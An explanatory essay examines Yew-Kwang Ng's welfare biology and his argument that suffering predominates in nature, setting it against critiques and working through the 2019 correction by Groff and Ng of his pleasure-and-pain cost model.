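# Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that suffering predominates in nature

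## What Ng asked in 1995

Welfare biology is a proposed science of how well or badly living things fare, measured by what they feel. Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist at Monash University in Australia, suggested and named the field in his 1995 paper *Towards Welfare Biology*. He based it on three questions: which species are capable of welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and how it could be increased. He also argued that suffering in nature probably exceeds enjoyment.

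Ng specialised in welfare economics, which studies how a society could use its resources to make some people better off without making anyone worse off. Carpendale (2013), in *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, asked him how an economist came to write about animals. Ng had a rule against working after dinner and spent some of those evenings reading biology. He noticed that biologists studied the behaviour, anatomy, evolution and numbers of animals but hardly studied their welfare. He modelled his three questions on the three that economics students learn (what to produce, how, and for whom), and he saw a similarity between economising in markets and economising in natural selection. The paper took him at least three times as long as any he had published before. He sent it to several people in biology departments, but none replied.

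Ng had a secure reputation as an economist. In *Welfare Biology as an Extension of Biology*, the journal version of the interview, Carpendale credits him with more than two hundred papers and the highest award of the Economic Society of Australia. Zach Groff later worked with Ng to correct the 1995 model. When he spoke about that work in *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?*, he described Ng as having anticipated by decades many ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

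### Earlier views

Before Ng, Darwin (1958) judged in *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* that happiness "decidedly prevails" among sentient beings, though he thought this would be very difficult to prove. He argued mainly that if all the members of a species habitually suffered to an extreme degree, they would neglect to breed, and that prolonged pain depresses an animal and weakens its power to act, whereas pleasure can last without doing so. Natural selection should therefore have made pleasure the everyday guide of behaviour and kept pain for sudden dangers.

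Both reasons are about animals that live long enough to form habits. A species persists as long as enough of its members breed, and an animal that dies in its first week dies before it can breed, whether or not it suffers. Darwin's argument could therefore be right about nearly all living adults and still not apply to most of the animals ever born.

The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, calls the belief that happiness is prevalent in nature the "idyllic view". He cites John Stuart Mill and Richard Dawkins as writers who disagreed. Mill, arguing against taking nature as a moral guide, wrote that animals divide almost without exception into "devourers and devoured". Anyone looking for signs of design in nature, he argued, would have to infer that the designer meant a large share of animals to spend their lives tormenting and eating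 the others. Dawkins (1995), in *God's Utility Function*, called the yearly total of suffering in the wild "beyond all decent contemplation". He argued that a gene that calmed a gazelle just before the killing bite would spread only if it improved its own chances of reaching later generations, and he saw no reason why it should.

However, neither passage establishes whether suffering outweighs enjoyment, since a world could contain an appalling amount of suffering and even more enjoyment. Ng wanted to know which was greater, and he needed a definition to answer that question.

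### Welfare as an area under a curve

Ng asks the reader to picture a graph with time along the bottom and the intensity of an animal's feeling up the side. A horizontal line marks neutrality. Feelings that are good in themselves lie above it, feelings that are bad in themselves below it. The animal's welfare over a period is the area above the line minus the area below. If f(t) is the intensity of feeling at time t, then over a life of length T

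W = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt

An animal that feels mildly good (+1) for ten hours and very bad (−6) for two has a welfare of 10 − 12 = −2. Intensity and duration both count, so brief agony can outweigh long, mild contentment, and an animal with a very short life can experience only a limited amount of either.

The definition needs a single scale. Ng thinks differences in quality matter only where they come down to quantities such as intensity, duration and side-effects. He does not mind whether he enjoys a beautiful view or a nice cup of tea, provided the feelings are equal in those respects. He also separates sentience from welfare. A creature might see colours or register a touch without liking or disliking anything, and its welfare would then always be zero. Welfare biology is therefore about affective sentients, beings that can feel good or bad.

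Ng insists that all this is factual. Economists call the study of what is the case positive and the study of what ought to happen normative. Whether a dog is suffering is a matter of fact, even if only the dog has the feeling. Ng remarks that his own toothache is subjective to him but still exists. If researchers found that some measure would make dogs happier, it would not follow that anyone ought to adopt it. That conclusion also requires a premise about value, such as that it is good to make some creatures better off when none become worse off. Likewise, an engineer can calculate that a bridge would be sound and cheap without recommending it.

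This seems right about single feelings but less obvious about sums of them. Subtracting suffering from enjoyment requires knowing how much feeding would balance a minute in a predator's jaws. Ng suggests looking for evidence in the choices animals make, their hormones and natural painkillers, and the repetitive movements of distressed animals. Such evidence may show that one state is worse than another, but it is much harder to see how it could establish how much pleasure offsets a given amount of pain. If there is no fact about that, whoever sets the scale is making a value judgement. Ng mentions the old philosophical dispute about qualities of pleasure but leaves it aside as too large for his paper.

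### Which species can have welfare

Purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of a mind. A goose that has started rolling a stray egg back to her nest will finish the movement after an experimenter has taken the egg away. But Ng warns against concluding that geese feel nothing. As a new driver he would look at the choke of his car, see that it was already pushed in, and reach out to push it anyway. One mechanical habit proves little in either direction, so he looks for a more general test and derives it from four assumptions:

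1. A major organ or function that adds nothing to fitness will not last, because it costs energy to maintain.
2. Consciousness adds nothing to fitness by itself. It can help only by changing what the animal does.
3. It changes what the animal does by influencing its choices, through reward and punishment.
4. Consciousness is a major function that nervous systems evolved.

Ng argues that if consciousness evolved and survived, it must have raised fitness, and that it could have done so only by guiding choice. Since it would be useless to an animal that never chooses, he concludes that species with only fixed responses are not conscious, leaving aside mutants that do not last. The flexibility that matters is what he calls "plasticity", the capacity to respond to the same situation in different ways. Learning is not enough, because some learning follows a fixed programme, as in imprinting, where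 a young bird attaches itself to an object it meets early in life. Ng does count potato washing by macaques as plastic.

The human brain makes up 2–3% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Ng argues that natural selection produced such an organ because a complicated environment presents too many possible situations for genes to specify the best response to each. The oystercatcher, a shore bird, has to learn how to open mussels, and slow learners often die. An inborn technique would save them but would probably be less flexible, whereas the birds use the learned skill on other shellfish too. An animal that chooses for itself also needs something to keep its choices in line with survival and breeding. On Ng's account, pleasure and pain do this, since eating when hungry feels good and injury hurts.

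Ng adds that if consciousness can affect behaviour only through reward and punishment, then every conscious species is an affective sentient. And if every plastic species is conscious, biologists could find out which animals have welfare by studying how flexibly they behave.

Ng acknowledges that much of this is open to dispute. Panpsychists, who believe that all matter has mental states, will deny that consciousness evolved. Some experiments suggest that awareness can arise after the brain has begun to act, and he concedes in a note that if it always does, the assumption that awareness guides choice is unlikely to be true. He calls the version with "only" much more debatable than the original, since people do risk death for political causes. He says only that it may not be unreasonable to accept the assumption that plastic species are conscious.

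A field biologist would need that last assumption most, and it has the least support. Ng finds it difficult to imagine an unconscious organism making such flexible choices. Yet he also points out that a computer can learn from its games of chess, and that a frog's spinal cord can learn something after surgeons cut it off from the brain. He can reply that this sort of learning follows a fixed pattern. But then telling real plasticity from its imitations may be nearly as hard as detecting consciousness, although Ng thinks it is the easier problem.

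The test is clearest for birds and mammals, which many biologists accept as plastic. Ng leaves the question open for other vertebrates and for invertebrates. When Carpendale asked him in 2013 about bullfrog tadpoles a few days old, he answered that nobody yet knows with any certainty whether they are sentient. He added that, given their numbers, even a 0.1% probability of sentience would matter enormously.

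### Many offspring or few

Tadpoles matter to Ng's question of whether welfare is positive or negative because he starts from clutch size, the number of eggs or young a parent produces at one time. In a stable population, a female leaves on average about one daughter that survives to breed, however many eggs she lays. So the larger the clutch, the larger the share of young that dies early.

Horta restates the point in the vocabulary of population biology. He begins with a standard equation for the growth of a population of size N:

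dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the rate at which a small population grows when nothing holds it back, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. Two reproductive strategies are named after these letters. K-selected species, such as elephants, have few offspring and invest heavily in each, while r-selected species have many and invest little in each, so most of the offspring die young. Horta counts most invertebrates, fishes and amphibians as r-selected. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, notes in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* that almost all the young of such species die within days or weeks.

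Horta himself calls the division a simplification, and biologists have criticised it more strongly. *r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002) reviews its history. The ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson proposed in 1967 that uncrowded environments favour fast population growth and crowded ones favour efficient use of resources. In 1970 Eric Pianka attached a list of traits to each side, including early breeding and small bodies for r-selection, and late breeding and large bodies for K-selection. The list did not hold up well. Sea turtles, for example, do not fit neatly on either side, because they live long but lay many eggs. Fruit flies bred under crowded conditions evolved into better competitors, but they did not acquire the life history that Pianka had predicted. By the early 1980s ecologists had largely turned to models of how the risk of death varies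 with age.

Horta also uses the letters loosely. He treats K as a measure of how well the young survive, but a fish population can have an enormous carrying capacity and lose nearly all its young. These problems don't weaken the argument about welfare, which depends on the fact that many species produce far more young than can survive. That is true whatever the evolutionary explanation. In this debate, "r-selected" is best read as a label for that pattern.

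### Three claims that differ

Writers on wild animals often run together three claims:

- Most animals that die young have net-negative lives, that is, lives with more suffering than enjoyment.
- Most animals have net-negative lives.
- Total suffering in nature exceeds total enjoyment.

Even if most animals that die young have net-negative lives, it does not follow that most animals do. Suppose 70% of animals die young, 60% of these have net-negative lives, and all the survivors have good lives. Then only 42% of animals have net-negative lives. In species with very large clutches, almost every animal dies young, so the proportion of all animals with net-negative lives is close to the proportion among those that die young, provided that the young can feel anything when they die.

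It is riskier to infer from how most animals fare whether total welfare is positive or negative. If ninety-nine of a hundred animals have a welfare of −1 and one has +200, nearly all of them have bad lives, but the total is +101. With the signs reversed, nearly all of them have good lives, but the total is −101 and suffering predominates. Ng's discussion of how welfare could be increased includes a case of this kind. He gives each survivor +2 and each animal that dies young −1. With ten offspring and three survivors, the total is −1. With five offspring and two survivors, it is +1, though three of the five have net-negative lives.

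If n animals die young for each survivor, each losing s units of welfare while the survivor gains e, the total is negative only when n × s is greater than e. Horta moves from the bad lives of the overwhelming majority to "far more suffering than happiness in nature" in a single sentence. He defends the step by pointing out that early deaths vastly outnumber survivors, which makes n very large. That may well be enough for some species, but the total also depends on s and e, and we can't infer those from the number of deaths. Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, a research summary for animal advocates, makes the opposite conjecture, that if the survivors live long enough, their pleasure may outweigh the suffering of the animals that died.

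Ng distinguished between two claims more clearly than many who cite him do. He inferred from starvation, predation and failed attempts to mate that animals that do not live to breed probably have negative welfare. He used a separate model, of the resources an organism spends on pleasure and pain, to argue that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment, and he called this result the Buddhist Premise. In an interview with Carpendale eighteen years later, Ng put the probability of that premise at more than 50%.

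## The argument from offspring that die young

Ng began his first argument by reprinting a table of how many young various animals produce in one breeding season. A starling lays four to six eggs, an American lobster about 8,500, a bullfrog between 6,000 and 20,000, and a scallop two million. In a stable population, all but about two of a female's lifetime offspring die before they can breed. Since she may breed in several seasons, the table understates the number of these deaths.

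Most of these offspring starve or are killed by predators, usually well before they are old enough to mate. Ng thinks they suffer, both because people know from their own experience what hunger and injury are like and because natural selection should favour animals that find such conditions unpleasant. If dogs did not suffer when injured, he writes, they would not still be around. He grants that an animal that avoids starvation and mates probably has a good life. But in many species only a few of the strongest males ever mate, so even many of the animals that grow up miss what he takes to be a major source of enjoyment. He finds it "difficult to imagine a positive welfare" for the typical life, which ends in starvation, capture or a failed struggle for mates.

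Natural selection does not correct this. Larger clutches leave more survivors up to a point, beyond which extra eggs reduce the number that live. Selection should settle near the clutch size that leaves the most survivors, regardless of how the other offspring fare. Ng thinks the outcome is close to maximum misery.

Ng infers negative welfare from early death because he finds it hard to imagine otherwise. But his category is broad enough to include both a tadpole that dies on its second day and a stag that grazes for ten years without ever mating, and it is easy to imagine that the stag had a good life. The philosophers Browning and Veit (2023) argue in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* that animals can get pleasure from eating, resting and company without leaving offspring. Ng's inference is much more plausible for the tadpole, provided the tadpole can feel.

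### The birth-rate example

Ng compared two family sizes, giving each survivor a welfare of +2 and each animal that dies young −1. Total welfare is −1 with ten offspring and +1 with five. The population with ten offspring trebles every generation, and the one with five doubles. If each starts with ten adults, total welfare after twenty generations is about −35 billion in the first population and about +10 million in the second.

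Ng chose the values himself. If he had given each survivor +3, the larger family would have scored +2. The example therefore illustrates how a population can grow fast without its members having good lives, but it isn't evidence that this happens in any real species.

The argument from clutch size assumes a stable population, but neither of these populations is stable. If we keep Ng's values but hold the population steady, each adult leaves one survivor (his imaginary animals breed without mating). Ten offspring then give 2 − 9 = −7, and five give 2 − 4 = −2. The total is positive only if an adult has fewer than three offspring. With 10,000 offspring, the survivor's life would have to outweigh 9,999 early deaths, which is why large clutches seem so decisive. But the −1 looks doubtful, because a tadpole that lives for three days may not lose half as much as a frog gains in several years.

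Ng drew a hopeful conclusion from the Lotka-Volterra model, a standard model of competing species. In that model, the sizes at which populations settle do not depend on their birth rates, so animals could have fewer young, and much better lives on average, without becoming scarcer. *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* cites field evidence consistent with this. Lower birth rates raised survival, juveniles seemed to benefit most, and there are signs of better body condition in horses, Soay sheep, rabbits and white-tailed deer. However, these are all mammals, and none has nearly as many young as a scallop.

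### Horta's cod

Horta put figures on the argument for a single stock of fish, the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. Researchers estimated the stock at 33,700 tons in 2007. At 33.7 kg a fish, that makes a million cod. He supposes that each lays two million eggs, which gives two trillion eggs, nearly all of which will die before adulthood. He then assumes a 0.1 chance that an egg becomes a young fish, a 0.1 chance that young fish are sentient, and ten seconds of suffering before each death:

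2,000,000,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200 billion seconds

That is about 6,338 years of suffering each time the cod spawn, or some 380,000 years over six decades.

Horta calls these assumptions extremely conservative, but one is not, because he assumes that all million fish lay eggs when roughly half must be male. He admits that 33.7 kg is too heavy for an average cod, and a lower average weight would mean more fish. The bigger problem is that he counts suffering but not enjoyment, so the figure doesn't show which is greater.

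The missing side of the comparison is the adults' lives. A million adults live a total of a million years between one yearly spawning and the next. If only the females lay, the young suffer for a total of about 3,170 years in that time. Suffering then predominates only if a second of dying is at least 316 times as bad as an average second of adult life is good, which may well be true. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that each of the young takes ten seconds to die. If they take ten minutes, the factor falls to about five, and if they take an hour, they spend more time dying in total than the adults spend alive.

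Browning and Veit rework the same case and reach the opposite result. They take one clutch of two million eggs, which on Horta's assumptions yields 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. They compare this with the lives of the two survivors, which last sixteen years each. They rate the suffering at the maximum intensity of 100 and the adults' lives at 0.1, and report that pleasure still outweighs suffering by more than eight to one. Their figures give a ratio of about five to one, since the pleasure comes to 1,168 (2 × 5,840 days × 0.1) and the suffering to about 231 (2.3 days × 100).

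The calculation also compares the suffering from a single spawning with the pleasure of two whole lives. In a stable population, a female leaves two survivors on average from all her spawnings together. If she spawns in ten seasons, the suffering comes to about 2,315, roughly twice the pleasure. But if we raise the adults' rating from 0.1 to 1, pleasure again exceeds suffering, by about five to one. The result depends on how good it is to be an adult cod, which nobody has measured.

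### Small animals and the price of a death

Horta credits Ng and "Alan Dawrst", the name under which Brian Tomasik first published his case in 2009, with recognizing the importance of reproductive strategies. In the later version for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik says he would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. If that trade is reasonable, an animal that lives for less than those several years can't enjoy enough to make up for its death, even if its life is pleasant until then. He exempts animals that live longer than about three years from this argument.

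Few animals do. Ng notes that adult small mammals and birds live for one to three years at most, and an adult horn fly for two to four weeks. He puts the number of insects at about 10¹⁸, with a similar number of copepods (tiny crustaceans). Even if it is doubtful that such creatures feel anything, they are so numerous that they account for nearly all of the expected suffering and happiness in nature (the amount multiplied by its probability). His argument therefore applies to adults as well as young, and it does not require daily life to be miserable. He guesses that a young beetle's life may be about neutral until it starts to die.

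The trade is the weak part of the argument because it is a human preference, formed by someone who can look forward to years of life and dread a particular death, and a beetle can do neither. Tomasik allows that the numbers would matter less if the intensity of feeling depended on the amount of nervous tissue. But that would not improve the beetle's own balance of pain and pleasure, since reducing both in the same proportion leaves their ratio unchanged. The beetle would only count for less relative to an elephant, so long-lived animals would count for more of the total.

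*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, objects more bluntly that nobody can show the lives of wild animals to be good or bad overall. It asks how many hours of eating grass equal five minutes of being eaten alive, and accuses Tomasik's side of picking out the worst moments. This objection is fair against anyone who claims to have measured such trade-offs. It is weaker against the claim that suffering probably predominates, which is all that Ng and Tomasik assert, although it should lower that probability.

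### When the young begin to feel

An animal that dies before it can feel adds no suffering or enjoyment to the total. Horta accepts that many of the young die this early. To estimate when feeling begins, Tomasik uses a report by the European Food Safety Authority on animals used in experiments. For fish and amphibians, the Authority places it at the stage when the young can feed themselves and no longer depend on food from the egg. Striped bass begin to hunt small crustaceans a few days after hatching, and an average female produces nearly half a million eggs. Tomasik concludes that a significant fraction of such young may well be conscious when they die.

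However, the Authority was deciding when the risk of suffering is high enough to justify protection, and a cautious regulator will set that point earlier than a biologist would date the first feeling. Browning and Veit add that larvae with undeveloped nerves and sense organs may be only dimly conscious. Ng's own test of consciousness is also a problem for his argument here. He argued that species with only fixed responses feel nothing. If the test is sound, it should also apply to stages of life, and a larva that only drifts and snaps at food would have no welfare even if the adult did.

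Horta replies that so many animals die young that the argument holds even if most of them are never sentient. In his cod calculation, he excludes 99% of the eggs and still counts 20 billion sentient deaths for a million adults. He seems right about the numbers. Uncertainty about early sentience reduces the total, but the sentient young would still outnumber the survivors unless the share excluded were about as high as the death rate.

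### How bad the deaths are

Browning and Veit think that writers exaggerate the pain of predation. Most predators kill prey quickly after catching it because it might otherwise escape, and many kill with a bite to the skull or neck. The prey may also be numb. Rats exposed to a cat became less sensitive to painful stimuli, and naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, reversed the effect. The explorer David Livingstone described being caught by a lion as "dreamy" and noticed his injuries only after he escaped.

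Dawkins could see no reason why a gene that calmed a dying gazelle should spread, but Browning and Veit give one. Pain helps an animal avoid injury and recover from it, but during an attack it may hinder escape. Selection can therefore favour numbness because it helps some animals escape, and those that are caught suffer less as a side effect.

Tomasik had already considered the body's natural painkillers, and he doubts that they have so large an effect. He cites a film in which a warthog screams for about two and a half minutes while a predator suffocates it. If injury reliably numbed animals, he adds, brutal slaughter on farms would hardly hurt either, yet most animal-welfare scientists think it is extremely painful. Both sides are generalising from a few large mammals. The evidence from rats does show that such a mechanism exists, but a rat that feels less pain may be just as terrified,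 and there is no comparable evidence for fish larvae.

Numbness does not relieve hunger either. Browning and Veit accept that animals can take days or weeks to die of starvation or disease, but they expect such deaths to be less intense, and short compared with most lifetimes. For a larva that starves in its first week, though, dying may take up much of its life. They answer that such a short life contains too few experiences to add much to the total. That is true of one larva, but it is much less reassuring when thousands die for each survivor.

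### What happens before death

Horta writes that most animals have "little (or no) happiness in their lives". Browning and Veit think this overlooks how feelings also reward animals for what they do. Hunger drives an animal to look for food, and taste and fullness reward it for eating. An animal that feels bad in the cold feels good in a warm den. Animals also enjoy play, company, courtship and exploration, and one study of birds' natural opioids suggests that birds enjoy singing for its own sake.

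Browning and Veit also doubt that wild animals live in constant fear. Tomasik cites experiments in which mice exposed to a cat for five minutes had poor memories weeks later, and studies of elk that are almost always on guard where there are wolves. Browning and Veit reply that laboratory rodents can't get away from the predator, and that watchfulness may be only caution. Chronic stress weakens the immune system, so selection should keep it rare. Tomasik agrees that evolution limits how dreadful life can be before death, because animals have to keep functioning, but he argues that this limit no longer applies once death is inevitable.

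Most of the pleasures on Browning and Veit's list belong to animals that have parents, companions or at least a few months to live. A newly hatched cod might enjoy eating if it finds food. Browning and Veit also suggest that simply being alive feels mildly good, because an animal that enjoys existing will try to go on existing. This is their only suggestion that would cover every larva, but it is also the most speculative. Tomasik thinks that animals' will to live is partly separate from how they feel. If he is right, an animal could struggle to survive without enjoying its life.

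### Counting lives and counting time

A count of bad lives does not settle how much suffering there is, because some lives last thousands of times longer than others. Hecht, in *The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals' welfare* (2021), offers a way to keep track of both. He defines "welfare expectancy" as the average welfare that an animal born into a population will have over its life:

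W₀ = Σ dₓ wₓ

Here dₓ is the probability at birth of dying at age x, wₓ is the total welfare in a life of that length, and the sum runs over every age up to the maximum. The sum matters because very different distributions of lifespans can have the same average. A life expectancy of three years could mean that every animal lives for three years, or that two-thirds live for one year and the rest for seven.

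Hecht also warns against assuming that a short life is like a portion of a long one. Young great crested newts in crowded ponds grow less and die more often, because they compete for food. Crowding helps adults survive, because each is less likely to be taken by a predator, and it helps them find mates. How the adults fare is therefore a poor guide to how the young fare, and the young are the majority. In his data on 152 populations of fish, birds, mammals and reptiles, most individuals live to only 10–30% of the age of the oldest known members of their species. Only sixteen of those populations are fish and none are insects, so the data are sparsest for the animals on which Horta and Tomasik rely most.

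He treats the pain of dying as a possible separate item to count, which clarifies the dispute over numbers. Enjoyment builds up with time lived, whereas the pain of dying occurs once per animal, regardless of its lifespan. Browning and Veit are therefore right that the survivors' long lives can outweigh a great many short ones, but Horta and Tomasik are also right that a species with thousands of deaths per adult lifetime incurs the pain of thousands of deaths. Demography can supply the time lived and the number of deaths, but not how much enjoyment it takes to offset the pain of dying. An earlier research note on the same idea, *The expected value of wild animal welfare is framed by age-specific survivorship*, recommends comparing populations only in relative terms, because we are "profoundly uncertain" whether pleasure or suffering dominates most animals' lives.

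Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, summarised models for 257 populations of 126 species and found that patterns of mortality vary too much for any universal classification of large groups. Ray-finned fishes have much shorter life expectancies than birds and mammals, but even some insects have fairly high rates of juvenile survival. Anyone applying the clutch-size argument to insects therefore needs to check which insects it fits.

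### Whether moments add up

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology at the University of Sydney, defends wild nature in his book *Living on Earth* and explained his view in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks some writers dwell almost obsessively on predation and forget that animals also lie in the sun and keep each other company. His deeper objection is to judging a life by adding up its good and bad hours. A person may have years of hardship and then achieve something that makes them worthwhile, and he believes the same can hold for some animals. He had watched a pair of birds fight off two aggressive parrots of another species and raise their young, and he thought it naive to judge how things had gone for them by counting the difficult hours.

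If Godfrey-Smith is right, Ng's area under a curve is the wrong measure even in principle. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Godfrey-Smith, suggested that people may reinterpret their hardships because it helps them cope, which would not make the hardships any less bad. He agreed that the bad parts remain bad but maintained that a brief period of great significance can outweigh them.

Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Living On Earth, Online Notes*, concedes that pain that never helped an animal should fade over the generations, but he expects this to limit suffering very little, since useful pain could still be extremely common. He offers the argument about achievement mainly for mammals, birds and other animals with complex nervous systems, and most of the deaths in Ng's table are outside that group. A cod larva that starves on its fourth day, for example, never achieves anything that could make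 up for its first three days.

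## The model of what pleasure and pain cost

Ng's second argument begins by asking why animals suffer at all. Eating feels good and starving feels bad, and the difference motivates an animal to look for food. But the difference could be just as large if starving felt slightly pleasant and eating felt ecstatic, and the animal would then have just as strong a reason to eat.

He answered that pleasure and pain cost energy and living tissue, which he thinks is why animals feel neutral most of the time. He also assumed diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of cost produces less additional feeling than the one before. A graph of feeling against cost is therefore concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening out. He assumed that this curve is roughly the same for enjoyment and suffering.

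If the curve is concave, the cost of a feeling rises faster than its intensity. Suppose a feeling of intensity 1 costs 1 unit and a feeling of intensity 2 costs 4. An animal could have a gap of 2 between success and failure by feeling +2 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, at a cost of 4. It could have the same gap by feeling +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, at a total cost of 2. Selection favours the arrangement with the lower cost, so animals suffer when they fail.

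### From the gap to an equation

Ng simplified every life to either a complete success, which brings enjoyment E, or a complete failure, which brings suffering S. For each animal that succeeds, n fail. C_E is the cost of one successful animal's enjoyment and C_S the cost of one failing animal's suffering. The gap between success and failure is E + S, because S measures the size of the suffering (+5 and −3 are 8 apart). Ng assumed that evolution makes this gap as large as it can for a given total cost:

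maximise E(C_E) + S(C_S), where C_E + nC_S is constant

At the best division, shifting a little of the budget from one side to the other cannot widen the gap. One more unit spent on the successful animal raises E by E′, the slope of the curve at that point. The same unit spread over n failing animals raises the suffering of each by S′/n. These must be equal, so

nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

Ng at first suspected that this would hold only for naive animals. A rational animal would know its poor odds and might not be moved by a prize it will probably never win. He checked by supposing that the animal chooses an effort Y, which has a probability P(Y) of bringing success and an unpleasantness D(Y). It then maximises

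P(Y)E − (1 − P(Y))S − D(Y)

A little more effort makes E more likely and S less likely by the same amount, so the benefit is P′(Y) × (E + S). The animal's effort still depends on the sum of E and S, and the equation still holds. It also holds if the effort uses up part of the budget.

When there is one failure per success, the two sides are symmetrical, so E equals S. When there are n failures per success, with n greater than one, the curve must be n times as steep at C_S as at C_E. A concave curve is steepest near its start, so C_S must be smaller than C_E, and each failing animal suffers less than a successful one enjoys. Animals with worse odds therefore have more enjoyment from success relative to their suffering from failure. Ng had not expected this result, which he called "God-made fairness" between species.

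Ng then concluded that total suffering, nS, still exceeds total enjoyment, E, whenever n is greater than 1. This conclusion is the Buddhist Premise, and he did not derive it. He drew a curve, marked the points for two failures per success, and wrote that it is "easy to see" that the suffering of the two that fail outweighs the enjoyment of the one that succeeds. That may well be true of the curve he drew, but not of every concave curve.

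### The error

Groff and Ng published the correction in 2019. As n rises, more animals suffer, but each suffers less relative to what a successful animal enjoys. Ng had noticed both effects in 1995 and assumed that the first would always outweigh the second.

Suppose, for example, that the intensity of a feeling is the square root of its cost, which is a concave curve, and that nine animals fail for each one that succeeds. If 90 units of cost are divided equally among the ten, the successful animal's enjoyment and each failing animal's suffering have intensity 3, so the gap between success and failure is 6. The gap reaches its maximum of 10 when the successful animal gets 81 units and each failing one gets 1, which makes enjoyment 9 and suffering 1. The nine failing animals then suffer a total of 9, equal to the successful animal's enjoyment.

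The square root is one of the power functions, C^a, where a lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller a means a curve that flattens sooner. For these functions Ng's equation gives C_E = n^(1/(1−a)) × C_S. Raising both sides to the power a gives E = n^(a/(1−a)) × S, and therefore

nS/E = n^((1−2a)/(1−a))

With nine failures per success, the results are:

| a | Enjoyment of one success ÷ suffering of one failure | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment |
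|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 729 | 1/81 |
| 1/2 | 9 | 1 |
| 1/4 | about 2.1 | about 4.3 |

All three curves are concave, but enjoyment predominates on one, suffering predominates on another, and the two balance on the square root curve. Groff and Ng used a = 3/4 as their counterexample.

They also found a condition under which the Buddhist Premise does hold. Ng's equation says that n = S′/E′. Substituting this into nS > E gives

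S × S′ > E × E′

The product S × S′ is half the slope of S², and likewise for E. So suffering predominates if the squared curve is steeper at C_S than at C_E. Since C_S is the smaller cost, this is true whenever the squared curve is also concave, meaning that it flattens as cost rises. Squaring C^a gives C^(2a), which flattens only if a is below 1/2. Concavity is sufficient but not necessary, because a squared curve that is convex over part of its range can still be steeper at C_S than at C_E.

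Nobody knows whether the real curve meets this condition. Groff and Ng cite evidence that animals get used to repeated stimuli, that people gain less from each further unit of a good, and that people and animals respond to risk in similar ways. This suggests that the curve flattens, but not how fast. Ng had cited Stevens' power law, which relates the strength of a sensation to a power of the stimulus, and argued that replacing the stimulus with its cost to the animal would make no difference if cost rises at least in proportion. The curve would then stay concave, but the exponent now matters too. If sensation grows as the stimulus to the power 0.8, the curve favours enjoyment, but if cost grows as the square of the stimulus, sensation grows as cost to the power 0.4 and the curve favours suffering.

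### A logarithmic example

To see how the model behaves, Groff and Ng tried the curve ln(αC + 1), where α governs how quickly feeling grows with cost. They chose a logarithm partly because of the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, under which the smallest change people notice is proportional to the size of the original. The difference between lines of 10 cm and 11 cm is about as noticeable as the difference between lines of 100 cm and 110 cm, while a 101 cm line does not look longer than a 100 cm one. Surveys also find that life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Neither finding concerns the biological cost of a feeling, and Groff told an audience that both analogies require "huge leaps".

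The square of this curve gets steeper at first and flattens only when C exceeds about 1.7/α, so the answer depends on the size of the budget. Let M be the budget per animal, which gives one success and its n failures a total of M(n + 1). (The main text of the paper makes M the whole total, but the derivation in its appendix uses the budget per animal.) The average excess of suffering over enjoyment is then

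(1/(n+1)) × ln[ ((αM + 1)(n + 1)/2)^(n−1) / nⁿ ]

If α = 1 and nine animals fail for each one that succeeds, the best division of a budget of 1 unit per animal gives the successful animal 9 units and each failing animal a ninth of a unit. Enjoyment is then 2.3 and total suffering 0.95. With 3 units per animal, the successful animal gets 19 units and each failing one about 1.2, so enjoyment rises to 3.0 and total suffering to 7.2. The larger budget turns net enjoyment into net suffering, even though the odds and the curve are the same.

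A higher failure rate can increase either average net suffering or average net enjoyment, depending on the budget. When failures per success rise from two to four, average net suffering rises from 0.14 to 0.27 with a budget of 3, but average net enjoyment rises from 0.10 to 0.14 with a budget of 1.

M is hard to interpret in a real animal. Groff and Ng suggest that it stands for the intensity of the animal's experience or perhaps its size, which would mean that larger animals tend more towards suffering. But they add that a larger nervous system may need more resources to produce the same feeling. In that case α would be lower, and the difference between larger and smaller animals might disappear.

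They also think nature seems to fit the trade-off, because species that lose most of their young have short lives, which may limit suffering. This is weak support, because a short life also limits enjoyment. The model is about how intensely animals feel, and lifespans are not evidence of that.

### Where the cost falls

The model depends on costs because an animal's behaviour reveals only the difference in feeling between success and failure, not where the zero point between pleasure and pain lies. Tomasik makes this point in Reducing Suffering's *Fitness considerations for the suffering of short-lived animals*. Even if an animal's feelings perfectly tracked its prospects of reproducing, everything in its life might be pleasant, or everything painful, to varying degrees. Ng uses costs to set the zero point, since having no feeling costs nothing and strong feelings of either kind cost a lot.

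But biologists have not identified these costs. Groff and Ng suggest that they could come from making the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, from the brain's use of glucose, or from side effects such as distraction by an intense feeling. When an audience member called the idea counterintuitive, Groff answered that "cost" stands in for a complex web of connections, and that without some limit animals would have infinitely strong feelings. That is a good reason to think that something limits feeling, but it does not show that the limit works like a cost with diminishing returns. *Most animals have bad lives*, a 2025 essay defending the view that most wild animals are better off never having lived, suggests that evolution may produce pain at very little cost even in simple animals.

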